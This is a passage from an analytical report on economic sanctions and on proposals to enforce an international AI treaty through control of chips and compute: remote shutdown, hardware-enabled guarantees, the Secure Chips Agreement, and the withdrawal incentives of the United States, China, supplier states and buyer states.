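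Cooperation among senders is also associated with success. In TIES, 51 percent of multilateral sanctions succeeded under the strict definition, compared with 31 percent of unilateral ones. Coalitions may succeed more often because they close off the target's alternatives, or because governments find it easier to assemble them against a target that is already isolated. Even a large coalition can leave gaps, as when members of the League of Nations sanctioned Italy but kept selling it oil.

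### Third countries, and the CNAS review

Sanctions usually do economic damage, but their success rates are low, partly because targets can trade with third countries. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24 percent, relative to its trade with other countries. Trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than rerouting goods alone would predict, which suggests that Russia and these countries lowered the cost of trading with each other. The researchers warn that the war has made the trade data less reliable.

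The sender can also pressure third countries into helping it. Felbermayr and colleagues cite work finding that sanctions, on average, reduce the target's trade with countries that never joined them. In Cuba's case, the estimated losses from American pressure on other countries exceeded those from the American embargo itself. Control of a hub gives a sender this kind of leverage, though the Cuban estimate covers all the means Washington has used against Cuba's partners, not just its control of hubs.

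In April 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease 2026). The review compares 20 past American campaigns, ranging from old embargoes and financial sanctions to technology controls and tariff threats, on 11 criteria commonly linked to success. Kilcrease chose the cases to represent different tools, periods and degrees of effectiveness, so they cannot be used to calculate how often such campaigns succeed.

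Kilcrease concludes that a target's adaptation is "inevitable and strategically consequential", because enough of it weakens American pressure everywhere. She also warns that badly judged pressure can harden a target's resolve, and wants officials to decide in advance what would count as failure. Her claim that single chokepoints matter less than the overall balance of economic power is more debatable. China's rare earth controls led Washington to suspend an export rule within weeks, despite the strength of the American economy. The claim may hold better over several years, as the target finds other suppliers.

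Kilcrease writes from the point of view of the state applying the pressure, which probably affects what she treats as a problem. She counts it as a drawback when a target builds its own payment system, though for the target this may be a very sensible decision.

### Do publics rally behind their governments?

Sanctions are supposed to work partly by causing hardship that turns the public against the policy that provoked the sanctions. The sociologist Johan Galtung, writing in 1967 about sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia, called this theory naive. Hardship can also increase support for the government by uniting people against the foreigners inflicting it, which political scientists call a rally effect. Mussolini's government exploited this effect in the 1930s by asking Italians to give their gold wedding rings to the state.

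The effect of sanctions on public opinion is hard to isolate in polls, because sanctions usually follow an event that also moves opinion. Vladimir Putin's approval rating jumped in the spring of 2014, just as Western governments began to impose sanctions, but Russia had also just annexed Crimea, which most Russians welcomed.

Survey experiments use random assignment to isolate the effect of reading about sanctions. Researchers give a random half of their respondents a short text about sanctions, then ask everyone the same questions. If 60 percent of those who read the text support the government, compared with 55 percent of the rest, the estimated effect is five points. With 1,000 respondents in two equal groups, the margin of error on that difference is about six points, so the survey could fail to detect a real five-point increase in support.

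In November 2015 the European Union required goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank to be labelled as such. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (2018), by Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit, found that the measure cost Israel little but increased hostility towards Europe and support for hardline policies.

They then ran an experiment that varied the kind of sanction and who imposed it. Respondents became willing to support concessions only when a country they regarded as a key strategic ally imposed a comprehensive boycott. This fits Drezner's argument about allies and suggests that mild measures by a distrusted sender are the worst choice, since they anger the public without giving it a reason to change course.

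The Israeli study examined a real event, the labelling decision, but a wave of violence had begun in Israel that autumn and could have hardened opinion by itself. Its experiment ruled out such coincidences, but the boycotts were hypothetical, so respondents had to guess how they would feel about losing their jobs or savings.

In *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* (2019), Timothy Frye reports two surveys of Russians in which some respondents received information about Western sanctions. The information did not rally them around the Russian government. Some groups became less supportive of it, and support for the countries behind the sanctions also fell. Respondents reacted more strongly to the reason for the sanctions, the annexation of Crimea, than to the sanctions themselves. The surge in Putin's popularity in 2014 therefore looks more like approval of the annexation than a reaction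 to foreign pressure.

Frye's respondents had long been hearing about sanctions on television, so a short reminder may have told them nothing new, which would make both a rally and a loss of support harder to detect. Some Russians may also have hidden their opinions from the interviewer. Random assignment spreads cautious people evenly between the groups, but if they give the safe answer whatever they have read, the measured effect is smaller than the true one.

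Public reaction also depends on the subject of the dispute. *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion* (2020), by Dimitar Gueorguiev, McDowell and David Steinberg, examines American pressure on China over the value of the yuan. Many people have no firm view on the right exchange rate, and a stronger yuan would help Chinese consumers of imports while hurting exporters. In the territorial dispute over Crimea, by contrast, few Russians stood to gain personally from giving it back, and its return would have been a national humiliation.

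### When publics blame their own government

These experiments do not show that sanctions generally rally the public. The reaction seems to depend most on what people already thought of the disputed policy. Supporters have a reason to resent the sender, while doubters have a new argument against the policy. The sender's identity matters too, as Israelis distinguished between a critic and a protector. The Russian results show that respondents can think less of both the foreign government and their own, so hostility to the hub state is weak evidence that the target's leaders are safe.

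A target's institutions affect whether public discontent changes its policy. Felbermayr and colleagues cite research finding that targets are more likely to comply if they are democratic, economically more equal or politically volatile. Autocrats can shift the costs of sanctions onto people with no vote and blame foreigners for the hardship. But Iacoviello also cites work suggesting that sanctions can endanger autocrats because they lack democratic legitimacy when the economy deteriorates. Both findings can be true, since sanctions can threaten a leader's hold on office without making the government comply.

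Foreign pressure works better when some people in the target country already want what foreign governments are demanding. In a study of American trade disputes with Japan, summarised by Gurney and colleagues, Leonard Schoppa found that Washington was more successful when its demands strengthened Japanese reformers than when it simply pressured the government.

In Gurney and colleagues' model, pressure flows through a target's companies and citizens until the government notices where it comes from and mobilises against it. The model assumes this switch to resistance, so its simulations can suggest how to delay a backlash but cannot show how often one happens.

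Controls on advanced chips give the public less to react to than a boycott or a frozen currency would. Few Chinese households buy AI processors, so higher costs reach them slowly, through the companies that do. Households are likely to see the dispute as a question of national standing, which should encourage them to rally behind their government. The companies, however, tried to buy Nvidia's chips whenever they could.

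Surveys also measure opinion minutes after respondents read a text, or at most weeks after an event, while substitutes take years to develop. Japan was still supporting its Australian rare earth supplier long after the fishing boat incident had left the news. Public anger may have helped officials get the first budget approved, but to find out whether taxpayers will keep paying for a more expensive or slower substitute, researchers would have to interview the same people again several years later.

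## Proposals to rest an AI treaty on control of compute

As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI development by controlling compute. Researchers have published several designs for one, including a full fifteen-article draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI far better than people at every cognitive task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concedes that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt its draft.

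The closest existing arrangement to such a treaty is the chip export controls run by the United States and its allies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees these controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime for chips. But they are national laws, and China cannot get them lifted by accepting inspections. Under the proposed treaties it could, because a state would receive chips, or keep the ones it had, as long as it followed agreed limits. The strength of such a treaty would depend partly on what a member would lose by leaving.

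### Refusing chips, disabling them and closing cloud accounts

Refusing to sell new chips is the slowest penalty to take effect. Belfield argues that the best chips are hard to stockpile because they become outdated within years or even months, so a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. This argument applies better to commercial competition than to a treaty, since a state that left the treaty could exceed its limits without the newest chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, the most their draft would allow for training one model. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would need just over a day.

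A remote shutdown, which disables chips already installed, would work much faster. In most designs the chip needs a signed electronic licence, and it slows down or stops if the licence expires. A chip with a one-month licence would stop within a month of the last renewal. This is the only penalty that affects chips a state already has in its own data centres. It is also the one governments have most reason to fear. Chinese regulators objected to Nvidia's H20 on the mere suggestion that it could be shut down remotely.

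Denying cloud access takes effect at once, but it only hurts states that rent their computing power, as most do. The United States and China do not need to. The quickest penalty available today would therefore work on the members least able to build dangerous AI alone. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let non-members keep renting monitored chips inside member states, though they note that members could ban this, along with access to AI models over the internet.

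The main proposals combine these penalties in different ways. Two of the designs below come from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last part of a study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

| Design | Hub | Who would control it | What members get | What happens to a state that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
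| Secure Chips Agreement | Supply of advanced chips | The United States and its chip-producing allies | Permission to import chips | It gets no new chips |
| Chips that enforce shared rules | Approval of updates to the chips | A few major states jointly | Use of the chips and some say over the rules | Its chips go on enforcing the rules, and lock if it stops updating them |
| Chips that only verify | Reports from the chips | Each member checks the others | Assurance about rivals | Other members stop complying too |
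| Draft superintelligence agreement | Chip production and declared data centres | The United States and China at first | The right to buy and run monitored chips | It must give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment |

### Supplying only compliant states

Belfield models his Secure Chips Agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states that do not meet International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. A similar agency for AI would set standards for regulating the largest training runs and check whether each state met them. Only states that met them could import advanced chips in large numbers, although suppliers could reconsider the others if they later complied.

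The agreement would need active help from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield points out that each of the controlled goods in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three. He would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity number and could at first rely on reports from six companies. Audits of suppliers would follow, then security features on the chips. The producing states would withhold chips from countries outside the scheme only in the last phase.

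Belfield doubts that China would join the agency and expects its members to be American allies. He cites antagonism between the United States and China, China's objections to the export controls, and Western fears of espionage. The scheme would then leave out the state with the best prospects of building its own supply of chips. It could still put pressure on countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips and had no effective rules for advanced AI when he wrote.

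Belfield concedes three drawbacks. The agreement would encourage smuggling, research into training methods that need less compute, and domestic chip industries. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would divide states into those that may have a technology and those that may not. It could also increase tension with China. He replies to the first point that the export controls already create these incentives and that chip independence is "years if not decades away". That was a reasonable estimate in 2024, and China still depends on foreign technology for the best chips. But Beijing has since kept most licensed H200s out of its market, so permission to import is a weaker reward for China than he assumed.

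He describes no procedure for withdrawing from the agreement. A state that left would presumably lose its imports and keep the chips it had already bought, unless they contained the remote enforcement feature he lists as an option for the third phase.

### Chips that enforce the rules

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip that reports on its use or limits it. Aarne and Petrie describe an ambitious version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It adds a second processor to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The second processor can prove to outsiders how the owner has used the chip without revealing the data. It can also block computations that break agreed rules, such as training a model above a set size before it has passed safety checks.

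A treaty could use only the reporting function. Members would prove to one another that they were following the rules, but could not switch off one another's chips. A government that stopped providing proof would expect the others to abandon their own limits. This arrangement has a panopticon effect but no chokepoint effect, so members would stay mainly out of fear of what their rivals would do if they left.

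The other version puts the rules into the chips. A small group of major states, which Aarne and Petrie call approvers, would each hold a digital key, and the chips would accept new rules only if all the approvers had signed them. Each update would expire after a period such as three months. A chip that had not received a new one by then would lock or fall back to a basic set of permitted uses. A member that announced it was leaving would still be unable to rewrite the rules on its own chips.

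Such a treaty would create a new hub. Unlike SWIFT, which serves commerce, it would exist only to give states control over one another's computing. Aarne and Petrie recognise the danger of abuse. If every approver had to sign every update, one refusal could eventually lock all the chips, so a government could demand almost anything in return for its signature. They suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules when the approvers disagree. But with three approvers, two could still jointly refuse an extension until the third gave in.

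Worse, one state could secretly remove the restrictions on its own chips and then block updates to everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie accept that even the chance of this could make chip-enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. They think a treaty based on verification would probably be more stable, because if a state were caught cheating, the others could drop their own limits immediately, whereas states with rule-enforcing chips would first have to find a way to remove the restrictions.

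They also concede that states able to produce their own chips could leave gradually by making new ones without the mechanism. The old chips would keep enforcing the rules, and other states would have time to react while the new factories started up. As a remedy, a footnote suggests deliberately spreading the supply chain so that no single state or bloc can produce chips alone. Aarne and Petrie observe that even now no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

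The footnote does not explain how to keep production divided. Members would have to give up the factories and suppliers that make independence possible, and inspectors would have to confirm that nobody was rebuilding them. China has been paying to build such factories and suppliers since 2014. Urenco is a partial precedent for shared production, but its owners wanted a supply of their own so that they would not remain dependent.

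### When leaving would pay

Aarne and Petrie include a small model of the decision to break an agreement. Two rival powers have agreed to limit AI, and keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Losing an AI race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. For the state that breaks the agreement first, the expected value is:

value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance that the first to break the agreement wins

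Suppose winning is worth 1.5, an uncontrolled race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and the first side to break the agreement has a 75 percent chance of winning. Breaking it first is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 1.01, almost the same as staying in. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a perceived risk of about 10 percent could be enough to keep both sides in.

That conclusion depends heavily on how much a government values winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the risk of catastrophe has to reach 33 percent before staying is the better choice. Many leaders would probably put the risk lower than that, or the value of winning higher.

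The model's only penalty for breaking the agreement is the return of the race, but control of compute could be included as a change in a state's chance of winning. If losing access to chips cut that chance from 75 to 50 percent, breaking the agreement would be worth 0.9 even to a state that valued winning at 2, so that state would stay in. The model is less useful for small states, because a country that could not win an AI race would compare the burden of the treaty's limits with the value of the chips and cloud services it would lose by leaving.

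### Declared clusters and a year's notice

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Members would have 120 days to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities open to inspection. A technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

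Members could own and use AI chips under supervision, and the technical body would normally approve sales between them. If China joined, this would reverse the American policy of restricting its access to the best chips. Non-members would normally get neither AI chips nor the machines to make them. They would also need special authorisation to buy other chips made with processes as old as 28 nanometres, so exclusion would affect many industries besides AI.

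Sales of chipmaking equipment would face stricter rules, even between members. The Council would have to agree to each sale after considering the risk that the buyer might withdraw. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a chip factory could supply a country for many years after it left the treaty. The Council could also cap annual chip production so that no member built up enough capacity for a sudden race. These clauses address the same gradual exit that worries Aarne and Petrie, but do so by limiting who may build factories.

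Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise. Scher and colleagues propose copying a nuclear arrangement in which Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Two outside powers would then supervise the most important factories in the supply chain, including China, which claims the island as its territory.

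A member could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition borrowed from arms control treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either send its large clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place the Council approved, or make them permanently inoperable. After withdrawing, it would still be subject to what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A single member could take such action without the Council's prior approval, though the Council would review it.

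Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no precedent for some of these conditions, and that it is difficult to make barriers to withdrawal work. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions. The year of notice is the weak point, because a government that has decided to build superintelligence has little reason to give up the hardware it needs. If it refuses, the remaining members must choose between sanctions and force. The threat of force might be credible against a small state, but it is much less credible between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

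The draft's commentary therefore lists stronger measures that the parties could add.

- The United States and China could install killswitches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.
- Factories could build new chips that need continuing approval from several states, which could stop approving a member that left.
- Members could place important data centres in third countries, where the hosts could confiscate or destroy the equipment after a withdrawal.

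The withdrawal article requires none of these. The verification article does allow remote deactivation of a facility while its state is still a member, if the Council cannot confirm that the facility is complying.

### How close the technology is

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys how governments could verify such treaties by locating compute, confirming that nobody is using it for a large training run, and checking safety tests of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the approaches would need years of research and development. But inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, and physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. The survey leaves enforcement and the sharing of benefits to others, so it does not deal with exit.

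One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. Answering users' questions sends little data across that link, but training a very large model requires many groups to exchange huge amounts. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing the owner's software. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, although advances in training across separate sites could make the limit less effective.

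Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, take most of their mechanisms from that survey and combine them into a "Compute Pause Button" for stopping large training runs. Their plan uses the whole chip supply chain as its hub. Chips would carry limits on total calculations and need renewable licences, a global registry would track them, and governments would cap production and exports. They argue that all three parts are necessary, but acknowledge that some mechanisms, especially those that require changes to hardware, are not ready for use.

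Estimates of how long on-chip controls would take to develop depend on the opponent they must withstand. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 report by Aarne and others for the Center for a New American Security, which estimated that workable but less secure versions could be ready within months, while versions able to withstand a capable state that feared being caught would take two to five years. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress over the following year, so in 2025 they still expected the more secure versions to take two to five years, arriving between 2027 and 2030. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one type of flexHEG, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

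The hardware features in use in 2026 help a government find chips or protect data, but they do not enforce limits on training. Nvidia offers location software, and its newer chips can run code in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. Scher and Thiergart warned that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. A treaty signed in 2026 would therefore have to rely on inspectors, declared facilities and control of new supplies.

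Once engineers finish a secure design, it still has to be added to existing chips or built into new ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that retrofitting could take one to two years if governments already know where the chips are. Otherwise the treaty would have to wait for new chips to replace old ones, which might take four years in total, according to the 2024 report. Until then, members would need to count and monitor the unmodified chips.

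Governments would also have to trust the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design it together and explain every choice, or that each could make its own security processor and the chip would lock if the two gave different results. An international body would then test a random sample of the finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised and inspectors examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device. Aarne and Petrie think the extra hardware might raise the cost of a chip by 10 percent instead of 5, which is much less than the premiums Chinese buyers already pay for Nvidia chips.

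## Whether dependence on compute would keep members in a treaty

A state would stay in an AI treaty for as long as membership was worth more to it than leaving. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use a condition of this kind for a foreign bank or company under pressure from a hub state. The company complies if the value of keeping its access, minus the cost of the hub state's demands, is at least as great as its outside option. For a treaty member the condition becomes:

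treaty's benefits + access to compute − treaty's burdens ≥ outside option

A member benefits from the treaty mainly through the assurance that rivals are keeping to the same limits. Staying also preserves its access to new chips, servicing and cloud accounts. In return, it accepts burdens that include inspections and whatever it gives up by not building more powerful AI. It would weigh all this against what it could do after leaving with the compute it still had. A member may also stay and cheat secretly, but this comparison covers only open exit.

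In Clayton and colleagues' model, the hub state raises its demands until the company gains nothing by complying. The company's profit then depends only on its outside option, so its government has a reason to improve that option even if it never expects to refuse. Treaty members negotiate their burdens and can keep more of the gains from cooperating. But a member with a better outside option can ask for higher limits or looser inspections as a condition of staying, so falling dependence may weaken the treaty before anyone leaves.

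### What improves the outside option

Making its own chips would be the most durable way for a country to improve its position outside the treaty, but also the slowest. Clayton and colleagues assume that a country can rearrange its purchases after a cut-off but cannot build a new industry in time, so it has to start building one before the cut-off. Japan's long wait for heavy rare earths from Lynas fits that assumption.

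Stockpiling chips reduces dependence sooner, but the chips wear out. A treaty that rewards compliance with chips would also help members stockpile them. A government planning to leave in three years could buy all the chips the rules allowed and leave while they were nearly new.

A state with no chip industry can improve its position only by finding another supplier. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two rival hub states that trade with each other and compete for influence over everyone else. A country that can buy from both can fall back on one when bargaining with the other. If Chinese technology is a good substitute for American technology, an American threat to cut off supply loses much of its force.

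Better algorithms let a state do more with its remaining chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a state that lost four fifths of its compute on leaving the treaty could, about 18 months later, match what its full stock could do on the day it left. This helps a state that wants to reach a particular capability more than it helps a state competing with rivals who have the same algorithms. Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient training, but the ban would bind a state only until it left.

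### A member that builds its own chips

When a hub state withholds an input, the buyer has to replace it with whatever it can still get. Clayton and colleagues calculate how much more the same useful quantity then costs. For a member that can supply part of its own compute, while the other members refuse to supply the rest, the formula is:

cost multiple = (1 ÷ member's own share)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's, and a higher σ means easier replacement. If a member makes 5 percent of the compute it uses and σ is 3, the cost multiple is the square root of 20, or about 4.5. An unchanged budget would then buy 22 percent of the compute the member had before.

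Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 3 between domestic and foreign goods, 6 between goods from different foreign countries, and 1.78 for financial services from different countries. They give no value for AI chips. The example below uses all three, and every other input is also an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- The member makes 5 percent of its own compute when it signs, 15 percent after four years, 30 percent after eight and 50 percent after twelve.
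- The other members supply the rest, and all of them would refuse at once if it left.
- Full access to compute is worth 100 a year to the member, and the value falls in proportion to the compute.
- The treaty's other benefits are worth 20 a year, and its burdens cost 70.

Membership is then worth 20 + 100 − 70 = 50 a year. The member leaves once its outside option, which the table shows for each value of σ, rises above 50.

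| Years after signing | Own share | Outside option, σ = 1.78 | Outside option, σ = 3 | Outside option, σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2 | 22 | 55 |
| 4 | 15% | 9 | 39 | 68 |
| 8 | 30% | 21 | 55 | 79 |
| 12 | 50% | 41 | 71 | 87 |

If σ is 3, the member stays until its own share passes 25 percent, in about the seventh year. If σ is 6, it would never have signed, because it could already do better alone with a 5 percent share. If σ is 1.78, it is still a member after twelve years and would leave only when its share reached 58 percent. The treaty and the factories are the same in all three cases, so whether dependence on compute holds members together depends largely on how easily they can replace foreign chips.

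The evidence is mixed on how easily states could replace foreign chips. Chinese companies were paying triple prices for H200 servers in late 2026, which suggests that domestic chips were a poor substitute. But Chinese officials thought domestic processors were good enough for much inference, the running of finished models. If a treaty banned large training runs, members would use their chips mostly for inference, so the foreign chips they stood to lose would be fairly replaceable. A state that left to train a very large model would find foreign chips harder to replace.

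The treaty's other benefits matter as much as the chips. If those benefits are worth 40 a year instead of 20, membership is worth 70. With σ at 3, the member then stays until its own share reaches 49 percent, in about the twelfth year. In this example, persuading a government that the treaty protects it from a dangerous race would keep it in for five more years with no change in the chip supply.

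The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell more at the same price, which is reasonable for a small country buying on a world market. But a member whose own chip factories were already at full capacity could not expand them quickly, so the table probably understates its loss in the first year or two. Counting installed chips instead shows how that loss would develop.

### Refusing new chips or disabling old ones

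Suppose a member has 100 units of compute, 10 from domestic chips and 90 from foreign chips that the remaining members could disable remotely. Assume that chips last five years, that their ages are evenly spread, and that domestic factories can make only enough chips to replace the domestic ones as they wear out.

If the other members refuse to sell new chips to a member that leaves, its stock falls by 18 units a year, from 100 to 10 over five years. If they disable its foreign chips, its stock falls to 10 units as soon as the licences expire. Over the five years, it gets a total of 275 units of annual computing under a refusal and 50 under a shutdown.

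Membership was worth 50 a year, or 250 over five years. A government that looked only five years ahead would therefore leave the treaty if the worst penalty were a refusal of new chips, but stay if it were a shutdown. Under a refusal, only a government that planned at least six years ahead would do better by staying. Training one very powerful model would take much less time than that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that defied the treaty could move quickly if its chips had been left in place. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

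These figures assume a constant world stock of chips. When the stock is growing fast, a state that is refused new chips falls behind its rivals before its old chips wear out, so refusal is a stronger penalty. A treaty that capped chip production, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow, would slow that growth and weaken the penalty.

A shutdown also depends on others keeping control of nearly all of a member's chips. If a member with 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones replaced 10 of the foreign chips with domestic ones, the share that others could disable would fall only from 90 to 80 percent, but the compute left after a shutdown would double. Clayton and colleagues find the same pattern in finance. They conclude that an alternative provider with a tenth of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the coercion by the United States and its allies.

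The threat of a chip shutdown would do the most to keep members in the treaty, but it is also the feature most likely to keep them from signing, since they would know about it beforehand. A government that feared a shutdown would keep its older, unmodified chips running as long as it could and order new ones from domestic factories. China's reaction to Nvidia's H20 chip showed that a government can have this fear with little evidence.

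### The United States

The United States, as the hub state, would lose least by leaving. American companies design most AI chips and run most of the large cloud services, although they need TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. To punish an American withdrawal, Taiwan and South Korea would have to stop supplying the country they rely on for defence, and the Netherlands would have to join them. That is hard to imagine, so only the treaty's benefits would keep the United States in.

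The closest precedent is the Iran nuclear agreement. When the United States left it, none of the other parties could withhold anything that Washington needed. A treaty enforced through American chips would have the same weakness, because the United States could cut off other members' chips but would be the hardest member to punish for leaving.

Aarne and Petrie's model gives an idea of how large the benefits would have to be to keep a state in an agreement. Suppose the leading state has an 80 percent chance of winning an AI race and values victory at 1.5 times the agreement. It should keep to the agreement only if it thinks an uncontrolled race carries more than a 17 percent risk of catastrophe. They suggest that the lagging side could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive. China might offer some, but it would have to keep making them for as long as it lagged behind.

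### China

China has the best prospects of building its own supply, and estimates of its progress fall on both sides of the example's threshold. IDC put the domestic share of China's AI cards at 41 percent in 2025, well above the 25 percent at which the example's member leaves the treaty when σ is 3. But that figure includes cards with foreign silicon and doesn't adjust for how powerful each card is. The share of its compute that China could sustain after a cut-off must be lower, perhaps by enough to keep it in the treaty.

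The value of 100 for access is probably also too high for Beijing. The government would decide whether to stay in a treaty, and by keeping out most of the licensed H200s it showed that it will accept less compute now to be less dependent later.

The other members also could not count on being able to cut off a departing member's chips. China's rare earth controls made Washington back down in 2025, and if China left an AI treaty, it could threaten to use them against any state that withheld chips. A cutoff would still hurt China, but how much would depend on a negotiation in which China had leverage too.

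Dependence on compute would help to keep China in a treaty for a while, most likely in the early years when its factories were weakest. China still lacks EUV machines and the best memory, and a treaty that ended American export controls would offer it more dependable supplies than the current licences do. If Beijing came to fear uncontrolled AI as much as it fears American pressure, it might accept a few more years of dependence on foreign chips.

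### The supplier states

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each control only part of the supply chain, so a country that left the treaty would lose access to the other parts. TSMC cannot make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines, and ASML, which makes those machines, earns its money from chipmakers in other member states. Leaving would therefore be expensive for all four countries. However, nobody has tested how their governments would weigh such a treaty, and this conclusion assumes that they would mainly consider trade and security.

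Supplier states are more likely to be tempted to stay in the treaty and stop enforcing its rules than to leave. A cap on chip production would cut their companies' sales, and a ban on sales to a state that had left would cut them further. The Dutch government, which has resisted American pressure over ASML's exports, might object less to rules it had helped write.

How much one supplier's defection matters depends on what the state leaving the treaty lacks. An ordinary buyer would gain little from Dutch EUV machines, because it would still need factories, memory and engineers. China has the factories and engineers, so access to the machines could remove one of its largest remaining obstacles to making advanced chips. A coalition of suppliers can therefore survive several defections when punishing a small state, but a single defection might be enough to make sanctions on China fail.

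Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American protection, as they did when they gave up their nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s. They would probably stay in an AI treaty for as long as Washington wanted them to, so their membership would be weak evidence that dependence on compute alone can keep states in a treaty.

### Buyers with no chip industry

Dependence would strongly discourage most other states from leaving. If a country makes none of its own compute, its own share is zero and the formula gives no finite cost for replacing the lost supply. If it rents its computing power from American companies, it could also lose access within hours.

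This holds only if no rival supplier is outside the treaty. If China left and could provide 10 percent of a buyer's compute, the cost multiple would be about 3.2 with σ at 3, and if it could provide 30 percent, the multiple would be 1.8. A Chinese exit could thus weaken the incentive for dozens of other countries to stay in the treaty.

In Clayton and colleagues' model of two hub states, countries that buy from both tend to do better when the hub states try to contain each other, because the two make opposing demands on them. These countries may do worse when the hub states accommodate each other. A treaty led by Washington and Beijing would affect buyers much as accommodation does, since it would turn two competing suppliers into partners. The parallel is loose, because the model contains no treaty and its hub states accommodate each other when their exports don't compete. But the parallel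 supports Scher and colleagues' expectation that a coalition led by the two powers could bring in nearly all other countries.

Most of these buyers are also the states least able to build dangerous AI alone. Control of compute would work well to keep them in the treaty, but it is less needed for them. Some could still matter as hosts, because a departing power would want data centres beyond the reach of the remaining members. Malaysia and Singapore, for example, have rented computing power to Chinese companies.

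### What consent changes

Treaty members would have agreed to the demands on them, unlike the states that provide most of the evidence on backlash. This is the best reason to expect less backlash than sanctions produce. The survey experiments on sanctions suggest that a public that already supported limits on AI would have less reason to resent the means of enforcing them, and Drezner's argument about allies also suggests there would be less backlash.

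Experience with dependent allies is also fairly encouraging. Europe's continued use of American payment and cloud services suggests many states will accept a hub they don't control when it is cheap and the hub state asks little of them. But an AI treaty would require much more of the strongest members, which would give up the chance to lead in a technology they may consider decisive. In the example, the treaty's burdens are 70 a year. If they were 20, the member would stay even if nobody could cut off its compute.

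Consent can also lapse, as India's did over the American fuel for its Tarapur reactors. A country that signs an AI treaty may elect a new government, change its estimate of the risks, or conclude that a rival is cheating. Once it wants to leave, the threat of losing compute makes it a target state like any other, except that it has had years inside the treaty to prepare.

Whether members would use those years to prepare would depend on what they expected. In the simplest version of their model, Clayton and colleagues find that every country completely blocks the hub state's financial service and relies on its own, because it expects the hub state to take all the gains from the shared one. They call this result stark, and their general model predicts only a tendency in that direction. The behavior of the German utilities in the 1970s fits the general model. They had signed their American contracts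 freely, but some still moved to a more expensive European supplier.

Consent probably makes backlash slower and less hostile, but it does not remove the cause, which is the fear of losing access if the terms or the politics change.

### Rules that bind the hub state

Limiting when the hub state may cut others off could reduce that fear. In Clayton and colleagues' basic model, a hub state does better if it commits to taking only a small fixed share of what access is worth. Other countries also gain, and they use its service as much as they would if nobody could coerce them. An AI treaty could include a similar commitment by listing the breaches that justify withholding chips and requiring a vote each time.

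Clayton and colleagues assume that the hub state keeps its promises. The American record, from the 1978 uranium contracts to the H20 chip, makes that doubtful. Rules have lasted better when several suppliers shared them, as with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's requirement for full safeguards, which no longer depended on one government's decisions.

### Shared control

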